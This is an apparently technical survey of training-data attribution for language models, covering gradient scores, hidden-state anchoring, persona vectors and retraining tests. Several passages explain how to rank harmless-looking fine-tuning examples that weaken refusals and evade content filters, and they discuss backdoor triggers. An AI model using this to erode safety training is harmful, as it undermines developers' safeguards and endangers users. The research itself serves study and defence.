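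The third step is necessary because developers rarely fine-tune language models with plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, which evens out the step sizes. On Adam's first step, a gradient of (3, 0.03) moves both parameters by almost the same amount, so a dot product with the plain gradient would use the wrong direction. Xia and colleagues adjust only the candidates' gradients, because the model is never trained on the reference examples.

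LESS tested these choices by training on the selected examples, which often gave better results than training on the whole pool. Averaged over three benchmarks, the full method scored 49.3 and random selection 46.0. Without the warm-up, the score fell to 46.2, so almost all of the benefit disappeared. That comparison also removed the Adam adjustment, because the running averages it uses come from the warm-up. But in another test, with a longer warm-up, the adjustment added only 0.8 points, so the warm-up itself probably matters more.

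Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU, and they filled 17.7 gigabytes once compressed. After that, selecting data for a new skill took less than a minute.

### Cosine, dot product and short answers

The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both gradients, so it compares only their directions. Take a query with the gradient (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and two candidates:

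| Candidate's gradient | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The dot product ranks the first candidate far ahead because its gradient is five times as long, while cosine similarity ranks the second slightly ahead because its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the query's.

For a single step of plain gradient descent, the dot product ranks the candidates correctly, because a step on the first candidate would lower the query's loss nearly five times as much. The cosine measures the improvement per unit of distance moved, so it ignores how much the model would learn from an example. A candidate with the gradient (0.008, 0.006) also has a cosine of 1.0, although the model has almost nothing left to learn from it.

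Xia and colleagues accepted this drawback because gradient length depends heavily on answer length. They averaged the loss over an answer's tokens, and the gradients of different tokens partly cancel. If the token gradients were independent, equally large and random in direction, the length of their average would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens, so a 100-token answer would have a gradient a fifth as long as that of a four-token answer. This is only a rough model because tokens in real text are related, but gradients did shrink as answers got longer in all the datasets they checked.

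The dot product therefore selected mostly short answers. Answers drawn at random from the pool averaged 105 tokens. For a benchmark of hard reasoning problems with worked solutions, the dot product selected answers averaging 19 tokens and the cosine 101. Training on the dot product's selection gave worse results than training on random examples. For the exam questions, the averages were 11 tokens with the dot product and 15 with the cosine. The cosine made little difference there, perhaps because the reference answers are single letters and short answers really are the closest match.

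In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found the same preference for short texts when they searched for examples that weaken a model's safety training, and they also switched to normalised gradients. In both cases the preference came from how the score treats length, so a selection full of short answers is weak evidence that short answers cause the behaviour.

### Making gradients small enough to store

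The full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing the gradients for a million examples would take 14 petabytes. Recomputing them for every query would be too slow, so researchers compress each gradient once and reuse the compressed version.

Random projection replaces a gradient with a much shorter list of numbers, each a random combination of the gradient's coordinates. In the simplest version, each number is the sum of the coordinates with random plus and minus signs. For the gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (3, 4), two plus signs give 1.4 and 7, whose product is 9.8. One plus and one minus give 0.2 and −1, whose product is −0.2. The average of the two products is 4.8, which is the dot product of the original gradients. With millions of coordinates, there are too many sign patterns to try them all, but a few thousand random ones give a good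 estimate. The typical error in a cosine is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of patterns, or about 0.01 for the 8,192 that LESS uses. Projection therefore preserves strong similarities well, but this error can hide weak ones.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) projects gradients into a smaller space, which makes it practical to correct for curvature again, at least within that space. It treats the trained model as linear near its final parameters, which reduces the problem to a logistic regression whose inputs are the projected gradients. The curvature matrix then has only one row per projected dimension, so it is easy to invert. TRAK also averages scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, because a single model's scores partly reflect its random seed. It still assumes that retraining would not move the model far from its current parameters.

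The random matrix used for the projection can itself be too large to store. For a model with 8 billion parameters, reducing each gradient to about 4,000 numbers would take a matrix of 128 terabytes. Software can generate the matrix piece by piece instead of storing it, but must still do the multiplication. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, solved this with a method called LoGra. Like EK-FAC, it uses the fact that a layer's gradient for one token is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. LoGra compresses the inputs and the output gradients separately, then multiplies the results. It never computes the full gradient, and its random matrices take up about 1 gigabyte. Garima and colleagues had already described this two-sided projection in an appendix in 2020.

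The dot products are still right on average, but they can be noisier because the inputs and output gradients are each represented by fewer random combinations. Choe and colleagues also tried replacing the random directions with the directions in which the inputs and output gradients vary most. They argue that this loses little, since damping in an influence function already suppresses low-curvature directions. On a model with 8 billion parameters, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC, largely because it could reuse stored gradients.

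LoRIF, the method that Li and colleagues developed, compresses the result again. Suppose LoGra reduces each side of a layer to 32 numbers. The projected gradient is then a table of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. LoRIF approximates the table by multiplying one column of 32 numbers by one row of 32, and stores only those 64. To compare two examples, it multiplies the dot product of their columns by the dot product of their rows, then adds up the results for all layers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the methods compare as follows:

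| Method | Numbers stored per example | Random numbers in the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 16.8 million | none |
| Ordinary random projection | 1,024 | 17 billion |
| Two-sided projection (LoGra) | 1,024 | 262,144 |
| Rank-one factors (LoRIF) | 64 | 262,144 |

A single column and row can represent the gradient of one token exactly. The gradient of a whole answer combines the gradients of many tokens, and LoRIF keeps only its strongest component in each layer. If training on an answer teaches a model two unrelated things, the stored gradient may omit the weaker one.

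Storing gradients as rank-one factors frees space for a larger projection, which raises the score more than the rank-one approximation lowers it. On OLMo-3-7B, LoGra's gradients took up 1,639 gibibytes and scored 0.55 on the test of one extra training step. The rank-one version of the same projection took up 81 gibibytes and scored 0.50. A much larger projection, also stored as rank-one factors, took up 647 gibibytes and scored 0.99.

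LoRIF also simplifies the curvature. It keeps the few hundred or few thousand directions in which the training gradients vary most, and treats the others as having no curvature except damping. If it kept no directions, the score would be the plain dot product. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) drops the curvature correction in a simplified version of its method for filtering fine-tuning data, because it needs only a ranking. But as A and B show, curvature can reverse a ranking, so only how well the filtering works can justify leaving it out.

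None of these methods avoids the initial pass over the data to compute the gradients.

### What a score at the start can't know

A gradient score computed before training describes only the first step. He et al. score candidates this way, then train on 100 of them for 25 steps (five passes in batches of 20). A run on the data that LESS selects takes more than 400 steps. Xia et al. suggest that gradients change substantially at the start of fine-tuning and less afterwards, which would explain why a short warm-up helps so much. But the warm-up uses random data, so its checkpoints show how a candidate would affect a model trained on a typical mixture, not one trained on the selected examples.

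The score also doesn't depend on which other examples are selected, so it double-counts near-copies, as sums of influence scores do. Xia and colleagues list this as one of their method's limitations.

An example's effect can change sign during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of various animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, and training on "dog" then helped it with "sparrow", since both are animals. Later it learned to tell mammals from birds, and training on "dog" hurt it on "sparrow". They saw the same reversal when they retrained the network without "dog". Removing an example for only part of the run had the largest effect at the stage when its influence score peaked. They also found abrupt changes in influence in language models, but the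 retraining evidence for a change of sign comes from this toy network.

Finally, an example's effect depends on when the model sees it. Wang and colleagues tracked examples' influence on the final model as the language model Pythia-410M trained on a sample of web and other text. Influence was high very briefly at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. In a related experiment, they chose training batches by gradient cosine, using the current model each time. Selecting this way for only the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of selecting throughout. Selecting in the late phase as well gave nearly all the benefit, with selection active for less than half of the run.

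## Comparing hidden states with reference examples

Computing a gradient for an example requires a forward pass and a backward pass through the model. Scores based on hidden states, the vectors each layer computes for every token, need only the forward pass. A developer looking for data that might weaken refusals can collect a few reference examples of a model complying with harmful requests, then rank candidate training examples by how close their hidden states are to those of the reference set.

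### One vector for each example

A text of 200 tokens has 200 hidden states in every layer, so the developer has to choose a layer and reduce its states to one vector. He et al. used the final-layer hidden state of the answer's last token. In a standard language model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last state reflects the whole example. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, also tested a plain average over all tokens. A third option is an average that gives later tokens more weight. The last token may mostly reflect how a text ends, while an average can obscure one revealing phrase in a long answer.

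Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, chose the layer by experiment. They scaled the weights of one layer at a time up or down by 10% or 20%, and counted how often the model then refused harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Scaling the 13th layer changed the count most in Llama 3 8B, and scaling the 18th changed it most in Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama 3, the 13th layer was also the best for finding data that weakens refusals. The test shows that the layer matters for refusing, but it doesn't measure the effect of any particular training example.

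Once each example had a vector, He and colleagues took each harmful reference example and selected the harmless-looking candidates whose vectors were most similar to its own, measured by cosine similarity.

### When resemblance goes with effect

This kind of score measures how similar two examples are in the model's hidden states, not whether a training example caused the model's behaviour. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe such a search in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* under the words "Similarity not causation". Their tool finds the training examples that the model represents most like its output, but they don't claim that those examples influenced the output.

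There is still a reason to expect resemblance and effect to go together. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, show that gradient-based scores split into a similarity term and terms for how far the model's output on each example is from the right one. The split is simplest in the last layer of weights, which turns a hidden state into predictions. For a single token:

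dot product of gradients = (dot product of hidden states) × (dot product of errors)

The error is a list of each token's predicted probability minus its correct value, which is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other token. If two examples have similar hidden states and similar errors, a training step on one also helps with the other. Relying on an informal version of this argument, He and colleagues expected candidates close to harmful examples to move the parameters along a similar path.

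Two studies of fine-tuning give this some support. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained student models on number sequences written by a teacher model that had been told to adopt a trait. During training, the students' hidden states shifted more and more in the teacher's trait direction. In students trained on sequences from a neutral teacher, alignment with that direction stayed at about 0.1. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that fine-tuning moved the hidden states of training and test prompts in more similar directions when those states overlapped more. Both results concern whole datasets, so they don't show that the position of a single example's hidden state predicts what a model will learn from it.

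The argument against comparing hidden states is that a similarity score leaves out the model's prediction errors. For example, two training examples might contain the same harmful request, with one answer beginning with "Sure" and the other with "Sorry". The hidden states just before the answers are identical, so their cosine is 1. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, the errors are (−0.5, 0.5) for the "Sure" example and (0.5, −0.5) for the "Sorry" example. Their dot product is −0.5, so training on either example makes the other answer less probable, even though the cosine is 1. If the model already gave "Sure" a probability of 0.99, the error on that example would be only (−0.01, 0.01). Training on it would change almost nothing, but the cosine would still be 1.

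Using the hidden state at the end of the answer helps, because by then the model has processed the words that differ. But both texts still contain the same request, which may dominate the comparison.

Direct comparisons suggest that the missing terms matter. Schoenegger and Roth computed 12 scores on seven language models and checked whether one score could predict which of two training examples another would rank higher. Hidden-state and gradient scores predicted each other's rankings with at most 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and they advise against using one family as a substitute for the other. They did not retrain any models, so their results don't show which family is right.

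*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution scores by fine-tuning a small model on many subsets of data and correlating its actual losses with those each score predicted. On a scale where 100 is perfect, last-layer hidden states averaged 3.9, and the gradient methods averaged between 11 and 18. Hidden states got their highest score, 11.9, on a dataset that mixes safe and unsafe answers, where most gradient methods scored about 25. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) also found that closeness in gradient space reliably predicted the loss on the reference examples after training, while closeness in hidden-state space did not.

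Comparing vectors works better when the vectors are trained to predict influence. Sun and colleagues also trained a small text encoder on the results of thousands of retraining runs, so that closeness between its vectors would predict the effect of training. It scored 26, higher than any of the gradient methods. Ordinary hidden states do worse because the model learned them for predicting the next token, and that training does not make distance between them match influence.

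### One-sided and two-sided anchoring

Ranking candidates by closeness to a reference set is called anchoring. The one-sided version uses only examples of the behaviour in question, often averaged into one vector so that each candidate needs a single comparison. The two-sided version adds an opposite set and subtracts:

two-sided score = (similarity to the harmful mean) − (similarity to the safe mean)

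He and colleagues needed only ten harmful requests to build both sets, pairing each request with a compliant answer in one set and a refusal in the other.

When the similarity is a dot product, the subtraction has a simple geometric meaning. For a candidate *x*:

*x* · (harmful mean) − *x* · (safe mean) = *x* · (harmful mean − safe mean)

The two-sided score is therefore a projection of the candidate onto the difference between the means. Anything the two sets have in common cancels out in that difference, so it can't affect the score.

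Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, the harmful mean is (1, 0.5) and the safe mean is (1, −0.5). The first coordinate might represent dangerous subject matter, which both sets share, and the second might represent complying as opposed to refusing. The difference between the means is (0, 1). Two candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate | Similarity to harmful mean | Similarity to safe mean | Two-sided score |
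|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Q = (0.2, 0.6) | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

One-sided anchoring ranks P first because P is about the same subject as the reference examples. P could be a leaflet on storing chemicals safely. Two-sided anchoring ranks Q first because Q lies well towards the complying side, even though it has little to do with the subject. Q contains nothing that a content filter would flag.

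Li, Li and colleagues subtract cosines instead of dot products. The result is still a projection, but the candidate and both means are first scaled to length 1. P again ranks above Q on the one-sided cosine (0.89 against 0.71) but below it on the two-sided score (0 against 0.85).

Subtracting the mean hidden state of the safe examples from that of the harmful ones removes only what the two sets share. If the harmful answers are long numbered lists and the safe ones are two-sentence refusals in plain prose, the result also reflects differences in length and layout. A harmless recipe could then score high because it is a list. The choice of safe examples therefore matters as much as the choice of harmful ones, and a developer can reduce the problem by matching the two sets in length and format.

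Anchoring also works with gradients, and the score is then easier to interpret. The dot product with the harmful mean estimates how much one training step on the candidate would lower the loss on compliant answers, and the dot product with the safe mean does the same for refusals. Since the loss is a negative log probability, subtracting the second from the first estimates how far the step would shift the odds from refusing towards complying. A score based on the harmful mean alone doesn't isolate this shift, because a step that makes compliant answers more probable may also make refusals more probable, for instance by teaching the model to write fluent English. He et al. added the safe set after gradient scores based only on the harmful set ranked the data badly, with even the lowest-scoring examples weakening refusals.

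He and colleagues used the gradient of only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing. They normalised the gradients, so their score reflects the direction of the shift in the odds but not its size.

### What all the candidates share

The examples in a training pool also share a common component, which can obscure the differences a developer cares about. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found that 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variance among gradients from long worked solutions to mathematics problems. Rankings based on those directions were similar whichever reference set produced them, and they identified the right one of five sets 56% of the time. This rose to 71% after the researchers subtracted the pool's average gradient and removed the 50 directions.

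Subtracting the pool's average is closely related to two-sided anchoring. If *m* is the average of the pool and *t* is the average of the reference set, then:

(*x* − *m*) · (*t* − *m*) = *x* · (*t* − *m*) − *m* · (*t* − *m*)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is a two-sided score with the pool itself as the opposite set. This is useful when a behaviour, such as skill at algebra, has no obvious opposite.

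Raw cosines are also hard to interpret when all the vectors share a component. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned a model separately on 24 traits and measured how each run shifted its hidden states on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine, even when the two traits led to opposite behaviour. One shared direction, which seems to reflect fine-tuning in general, made up about half the length of each shift. A cosine of 0.5 therefore means little without knowing the typical cosine between unrelated vectors.

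### Extracting a trait direction

The difference between two means can also define a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions in hidden-state space along which a trait such as sycophancy grows. The developer doesn't have to collect reference examples, because the model writes them. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and *Persona Matters* (2026) describe the procedure:

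1. Write instructions that ask the model to show the trait, in five wordings, and matching instructions that ask for the opposite. Put the same 20 questions to the model under each.
2. Have another model grade every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Keep only coherent answers that do what the instruction asked, usually with 50 as the threshold.
3. Run the model over each remaining answer and average the hidden states of the answer's tokens, separately for each layer.
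4. Subtract the average for the opposite answers from the average for the trait answers.

The result is one direction per layer, and researchers usually pick a layer near the middle of the model or somewhat later. Kowal and colleagues used layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. *SYNC* (2026) explains that the subtraction cancels the topic because both sets answer the same questions. Projecting a training example onto the trait direction is thus two-sided anchoring with reference sets that the model wrote.

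Researchers check that a direction is related to the trait by adding a multiple of it to the model's hidden states while the model writes. If the direction is right, the answers show more of the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy at many points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They found usable directions within the first 0.22% of training, and these still worked on the finished chat model.

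This shows that moving hidden states along the direction causes the model's answers to change, but data selection needs evidence that training on a text far along the direction would also change them. The direction also isn't unique. The earliest vectors still produced the trait, although their cosine with the final ones was only about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees). Two vectors that far apart could rank the same training data very differently.

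The procedure also fails when a model won't write answers that show a trait, because there is nothing to average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used a vector from a related fine-tuned model to recover directions that the standard procedure could not extract.

A more basic limit is that someone has to name the traits beforehand, so a dataset that causes some other problem would go unnoticed. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used directions for eight undesirable traits to compare two sets of training texts that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two sets on all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations, and even that difference was hard to interpret as a sign of misalignment.

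### Comparing the training answer with the model's own

The simplest way to use a trait direction is to project every training answer on it and rank the results. Kowal and colleagues call this the vector filter. Its weakness is that it takes no account of what the model would have said without training. Chen and colleagues' projection difference corrects for this. Let *v* be the trait direction, and let *a* be the average hidden state over an answer's tokens:

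projection difference = *v* · (*a* for the training answer − *a* for the model's own answer to the same prompt)

Suppose one training answer has a projection of 3.0 on the sycophancy direction, and the model's own answer to that prompt has 2.9. On a second prompt, the training answer has 1.5 and the model's own has −0.5. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, by 3.0 to 1.5, but the projection difference ranks the second higher, by 2.0 to 0.1, because the model already flatters the user on the first prompt and has little left to learn. Subtracting the model's own projection also removes much of the prompt's effect, since the prompt influences both answers. For example, a question about revenge may push hidden states towards "evil" whatever the answer is.

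The correction takes extra time because the model has to write an answer to every prompt in the pool. It also partly replaces the missing error terms.

### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues combined trait directions with influence functions in a method they call Concept Influence. An ordinary influence function estimates which training examples made one particular answer more probable, and the result can depend on incidental details of that answer. In one case, when the query was a violent reply about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, the influence function gave high scores to groups of training data about legal terms and tax relief.

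Concept Influence keeps the training example's gradient and the inverse Hessian but changes the query. In place of the loss on an answer, it uses the projection of the model's hidden state on *v* as the model processes a test prompt and answer:

score of *z* = −(gradient of the projection on *v*) · *H*⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on *z*)

A positive score means extra weight on *z* would push the hidden state further along the trait direction. Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign after their first formula. For test cases, they use the fine-tuned model's answers that a judge model graded highest for the trait.

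They then show that the projection difference and the vector filter follow from this formula through a series of simplifications.

The parameters affect the projection only through the hidden state, so we can use the chain rule to split the gradients at the layer. Let *J* be the table of how much each coordinate of the hidden state changes with each parameter. The test case and *z* each have their own *J*, because it depends on the text. The gradient of the projection is *J*ᵀ*v* for the test case. Likewise, the gradient of the loss on *z* is *J*ᵀ*g*, where *g* is the gradient of that loss with respect to the hidden state.

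**Drop the curvature.** Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix turns the score into:

−*v* · *M g*, where *M* = *J* (test case) × *J*ᵀ (training example)

Replacing *M* with the identity as well drops the link between the two texts. The formula becomes −*v* · *g*, which no longer includes the test case.

Moving the hidden state along the negative gradient, −*g*, would make the training answer more probable. Kowal and colleagues approximate this direction by the step from the model's own answer to the training answer, which gives the projection difference.

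**Drop the model's own answer.** What remains is *v* · *a* for the training answer, which is the vector filter.

Of these steps, removing *M* probably loses the most. *M* describes how much a parameter change that shifts the hidden state on the training example also shifts it on the test case. Suppose −*v* · *g* is 2 for an example of bad arithmetic. If *M* is close to the identity, training on the example will move the model's answers about revenge by a similar amount. If *M* is a tenth of the identity, the true score is 0.2. The developer wants to find out whether bad arithmetic affects answers about revenge, but setting *M* to the identity assumes that it does. This may be why the simpler scores did worse in Kowal and colleagues' tests when the training data covered very different subjects from the test questions.

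Replacing the gradient with a difference is an informal step. *g* describes how the hidden state should change for the model to produce the training answer, whereas the hidden states in the projection difference come from a model that has already read that answer. The gradient and the difference are probably related, but no theorem establishes that they are proportional. The last step preserves the ranking only if the model's own answers all have about the same projection, which is unlikely in a pool of varied prompts.

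The derivation therefore explains why the fast scores can work, and under what conditions, but doesn't guarantee that they will. What they offer in return is speed. Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 training examples. The last column assumes that the time grows in proportion to the number of examples:

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 16 hours |
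| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 13.4 days |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 13.5 days |

Concept Influence takes about as long as an ordinary influence function because it needs the same gradients. Most of the 85-second difference between the two fast methods is time spent generating the model's own answers. The times for the two slow methods exclude estimating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap between the slow and fast methods is wider.

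## Retraining tests of the scores

Researchers have to train models to check whether a score predicts the effect of training data, even when a derivation explains why it might. In the strictest test, they use the scores to predict how models trained on many different subsets of the data will behave. They then train those models and correlate the predictions with the results. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

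### How the test works

For one query, the test has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The sum is the prediction for that subset.
3. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on the query.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the results, which compares only their order.

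Researchers then average over many queries. An LDS of 1 means the scores put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means the order was no better than a random guess.

Suppose a training set has four examples, K, L, M and N, with scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A higher sum predicts a lower loss:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted order | Measured loss | Actual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, L | 8 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
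| K, N | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| L, M | 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| M, N | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 |

The scores put the middle two subsets in the wrong order. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the LDS is 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

The word "linear" refers to the sum, in which each example contributes a fixed amount whatever else is in the subset. If the training data contains two copies of an example and either one is enough to produce the behaviour, no set of fixed amounts can fully describe their effect, so even the best possible scores may get less than 1 on this test.

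The LDS also doesn't measure the size of the predicted effects, since multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves their order unchanged. It depends on the scores of all the examples, because random subsets contain examples from every part of the ranking. A method whose other scores were mostly noise could therefore get a low LDS even if it correctly identified the ten most harmful examples, which would be enough for a developer who only wants to remove those ten.

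### Cost and random variation

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) drew 100 subsets, each with half the data, and trained 50 models on each, which took 5,000 training runs for every setting they tested. This was feasible because the data were 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits. Even a scaled-down version of the test takes hundreds of runs, and *DATE-LM* describes scaling it beyond small language models as infeasible.

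The 50 repetitions are there to reduce noise. Ilyas and Engstrom split a method's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the result between runs

A better attribution method can reduce only the first part, because the second is random variation, which no method that uses only the data can predict.

This noise limits the LDS a method can reach. Suppose changing the subset and changing the random seed produce equal variance in the loss. A method that perfectly predicted the average result for every subset would then have a correlation of only about 0.71 with single runs, because half the variance is noise. Averaging 50 runs for each subset would raise the limit to about 0.99.

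A low LDS can therefore mean that the scores are poor or that the measurement is noisy. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) gives both as reasons for its best result of only about 0.21 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. LDS is informative for comparing methods on the same set of retrained models, but usually not for comparing results from different papers.

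Removing half of the data at a time also makes the effect easier to distinguish from noise, because it changes the model far more than removing one example would. But influence functions extrapolate from a tiny change, so a large removal tests them where they are least accurate.

### Does better curvature give better predictions?

Hong and colleagues used this test to compare versions of the curvature matrix in the influence formula, keeping the models and the measure the same. They started from the full Hessian and simplified it in steps, first using the Gauss-Newton version, then ignoring interactions between layers, and finally using EK-FAC and K-FAC, which omits EK-FAC's correction of the curvature along each direction.

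Hong and colleagues found that the LDS generally fell as the Hessian approximation got cruder. The full Hessian scored highest, closely followed by the Gauss-Newton version, and K-FAC scored lowest. The differences narrowed as the networks approached convergence. Adding layers lowered the LDS for every method.

Which simplification lowered LDS most depended on how long the network had trained. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton version accounted for only 3.5% of the total error in the curvature but 72% of the total drop in LDS, so a matrix can approximate the curvature closely and still lose information that matters for attribution. After 1,000 passes, this replacement accounted for 5% of the drop, while ignoring interactions between layers accounted for 47% and leaving out the correction for 39%.

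Hong and colleagues used small, fully connected networks, and a transformer's curvature may behave differently. They also left out damping, which the large-scale methods depend on.

### Computing influence through the training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom fix every random choice in training, so that runs differ only in their data. Their method doesn't use the inverse Hessian. It treats the training run as a function that takes the weight of each training example and returns the final model's loss on the query, and it computes the exact derivative of this function by working backwards from the last training step. At each step, it reloads the saved model state and the batch, calculates how the weight of each example in the batch affected the final loss through that step, and carries the gradient back to the previous step. The result includes how later training erodes the effect of an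 early step, which TracIn leaves out, and the model doesn't have to be at an optimum.

In each test, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data. For an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the LDS was 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

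The comparison probably favours MAGIC somewhat, because TRAK averages over several models to predict what a typical run would do, while this test measures predictions for one particular run. However, Ilyas and Engstrom point out that predicting single runs is the harder problem, since a method that could predict every run could also predict the average.

The method has three practical limits:

- Its accuracy falls as more data are removed, and the drop is clear at 20%, because the derivative describes only small changes.
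- Training has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures are not. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then miss the effect of the earliest data.
- Each query costs three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query on CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their cost barely rises with more queries, while MAGIC would need the equivalent of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs for 1,000 queries.

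### Poor results on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with low-rank adapters and compared three gradient-based scores with the similarity of last-token hidden states. One score was the dot product of gradients, and the other two, LiSSA and DataInf, also use an approximate inverse Hessian.

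They checked whether the top-ranked training example was of the same kind as the query. In one task, the fine-tuning data mixed harmful examples with harmless ones, and the query was a harmful answer. In others, the examples belonged to classes, such as five emotions or ten types of arithmetic problem. The last task used backdoors, which are trigger phrases that make a model comply with harmful requests, and the method had to find training examples with the same trigger. Llama-2-7B gave these results:

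| Task | Gradient-based scores | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 92.5–95% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Same emotion | 27–33% | 88.5% |
| Same grammatical transformation | 14–39% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem | 98–99% | 100% |
| Same trigger, one in use | 72–73% | 100% |
| Same trigger, five in use | 26–43% | 100% |

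Hidden states look nearly perfect in this table, partly because it counts only the top-ranked example. With Mistral-7B and 8% harmful data, the top example was harmful 96% of the time, but harmful examples made up only 16% of the top 20, compared with the 8% expected from random selection.

This also tests for resemblance, which favours scores based on hidden states. It assumes that the examples most like the query caused the answer. That assumption is sound for the harmful examples as a group. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the harmless examples alone left its attack success rate at 0.48%, while fine-tuning on the mixed data raised it to 90.48%. But these results don't show which of the harmful examples mattered for a particular answer.

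Li, Zhao and colleagues ran one retraining test. They collected the examples that each method ranked highest for a set of queries and fine-tuned new models on those alone. Models trained on the hidden-state selections did better at recognising emotions and transforming sentences, while models trained on any method's selections did about equally well on arithmetic. This is stronger evidence against the gradient scores than the label matching provides, although it tests how well the scores predict the behaviour of new models rather than what caused the original model's behaviour.

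### Three explanations for the failure

Li, Zhao and colleagues first blame the approximation of the inverse Hessian. Their results with LiSSA were almost the same as with the plain dot product, which suggests that damping had outweighed the curvature. They argue that this is hard to avoid in a large model because the Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, so its damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

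That argument also holds only if the curvature in those few directions is small compared with the damping constant λ. In a direction where the curvature is 9λ, the inverse is only a tenth of its value in a flat direction. Training gradients tend to lie mostly in the curved directions, so the correction could still matter a lot. The near-identical results probably reflect the damping in this experiment more than a general property of large models.

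Another explanation is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence. The gradient scores varied in accuracy from checkpoint to checkpoint, while hidden states stayed highly accurate. This fits the earlier observation that gradients can be tiny and noisy near the end of training.

The explanation they consider most fundamental is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the parameters by about the same distance as fine-tuning on harmful data, roughly 0.13 in each case. The harmless data barely changed the attack success rate, while the harmful data raised it by about 91 percentage points.

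However, an influence function also depends on the direction in which the parameters move, because it takes the dot product of the movement with the query's gradient. In the same experiment, the two fine-tuned models were about 0.18 apart. Two movements of length 0.13 at right angles to each other would end 0.184 apart, so the harmful and harmless data apparently pushed the parameters in almost unrelated directions, which an influence function could in principle detect.

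### Comparing the good and bad results

MAGIC is the best evidence that the definition of influence is not the problem. It computes the same kind of derivative for a language model fine-tuned with the same kind of adapters, and it predicts the results of retraining almost perfectly. The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest, because Ilyas and Engstrom also found the usual approximations useless on Gemma-2B.

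But the experiments differ in training and measurement as well as method. MAGIC uses a training procedure made smooth for the purpose, with every random choice held fixed, while Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way. MAGIC's measure is the change in loss after random removals, while theirs is mostly the label of the top-ranked example. Only the effect of the method has been tested in isolation, in the small networks that Hong and colleagues used.

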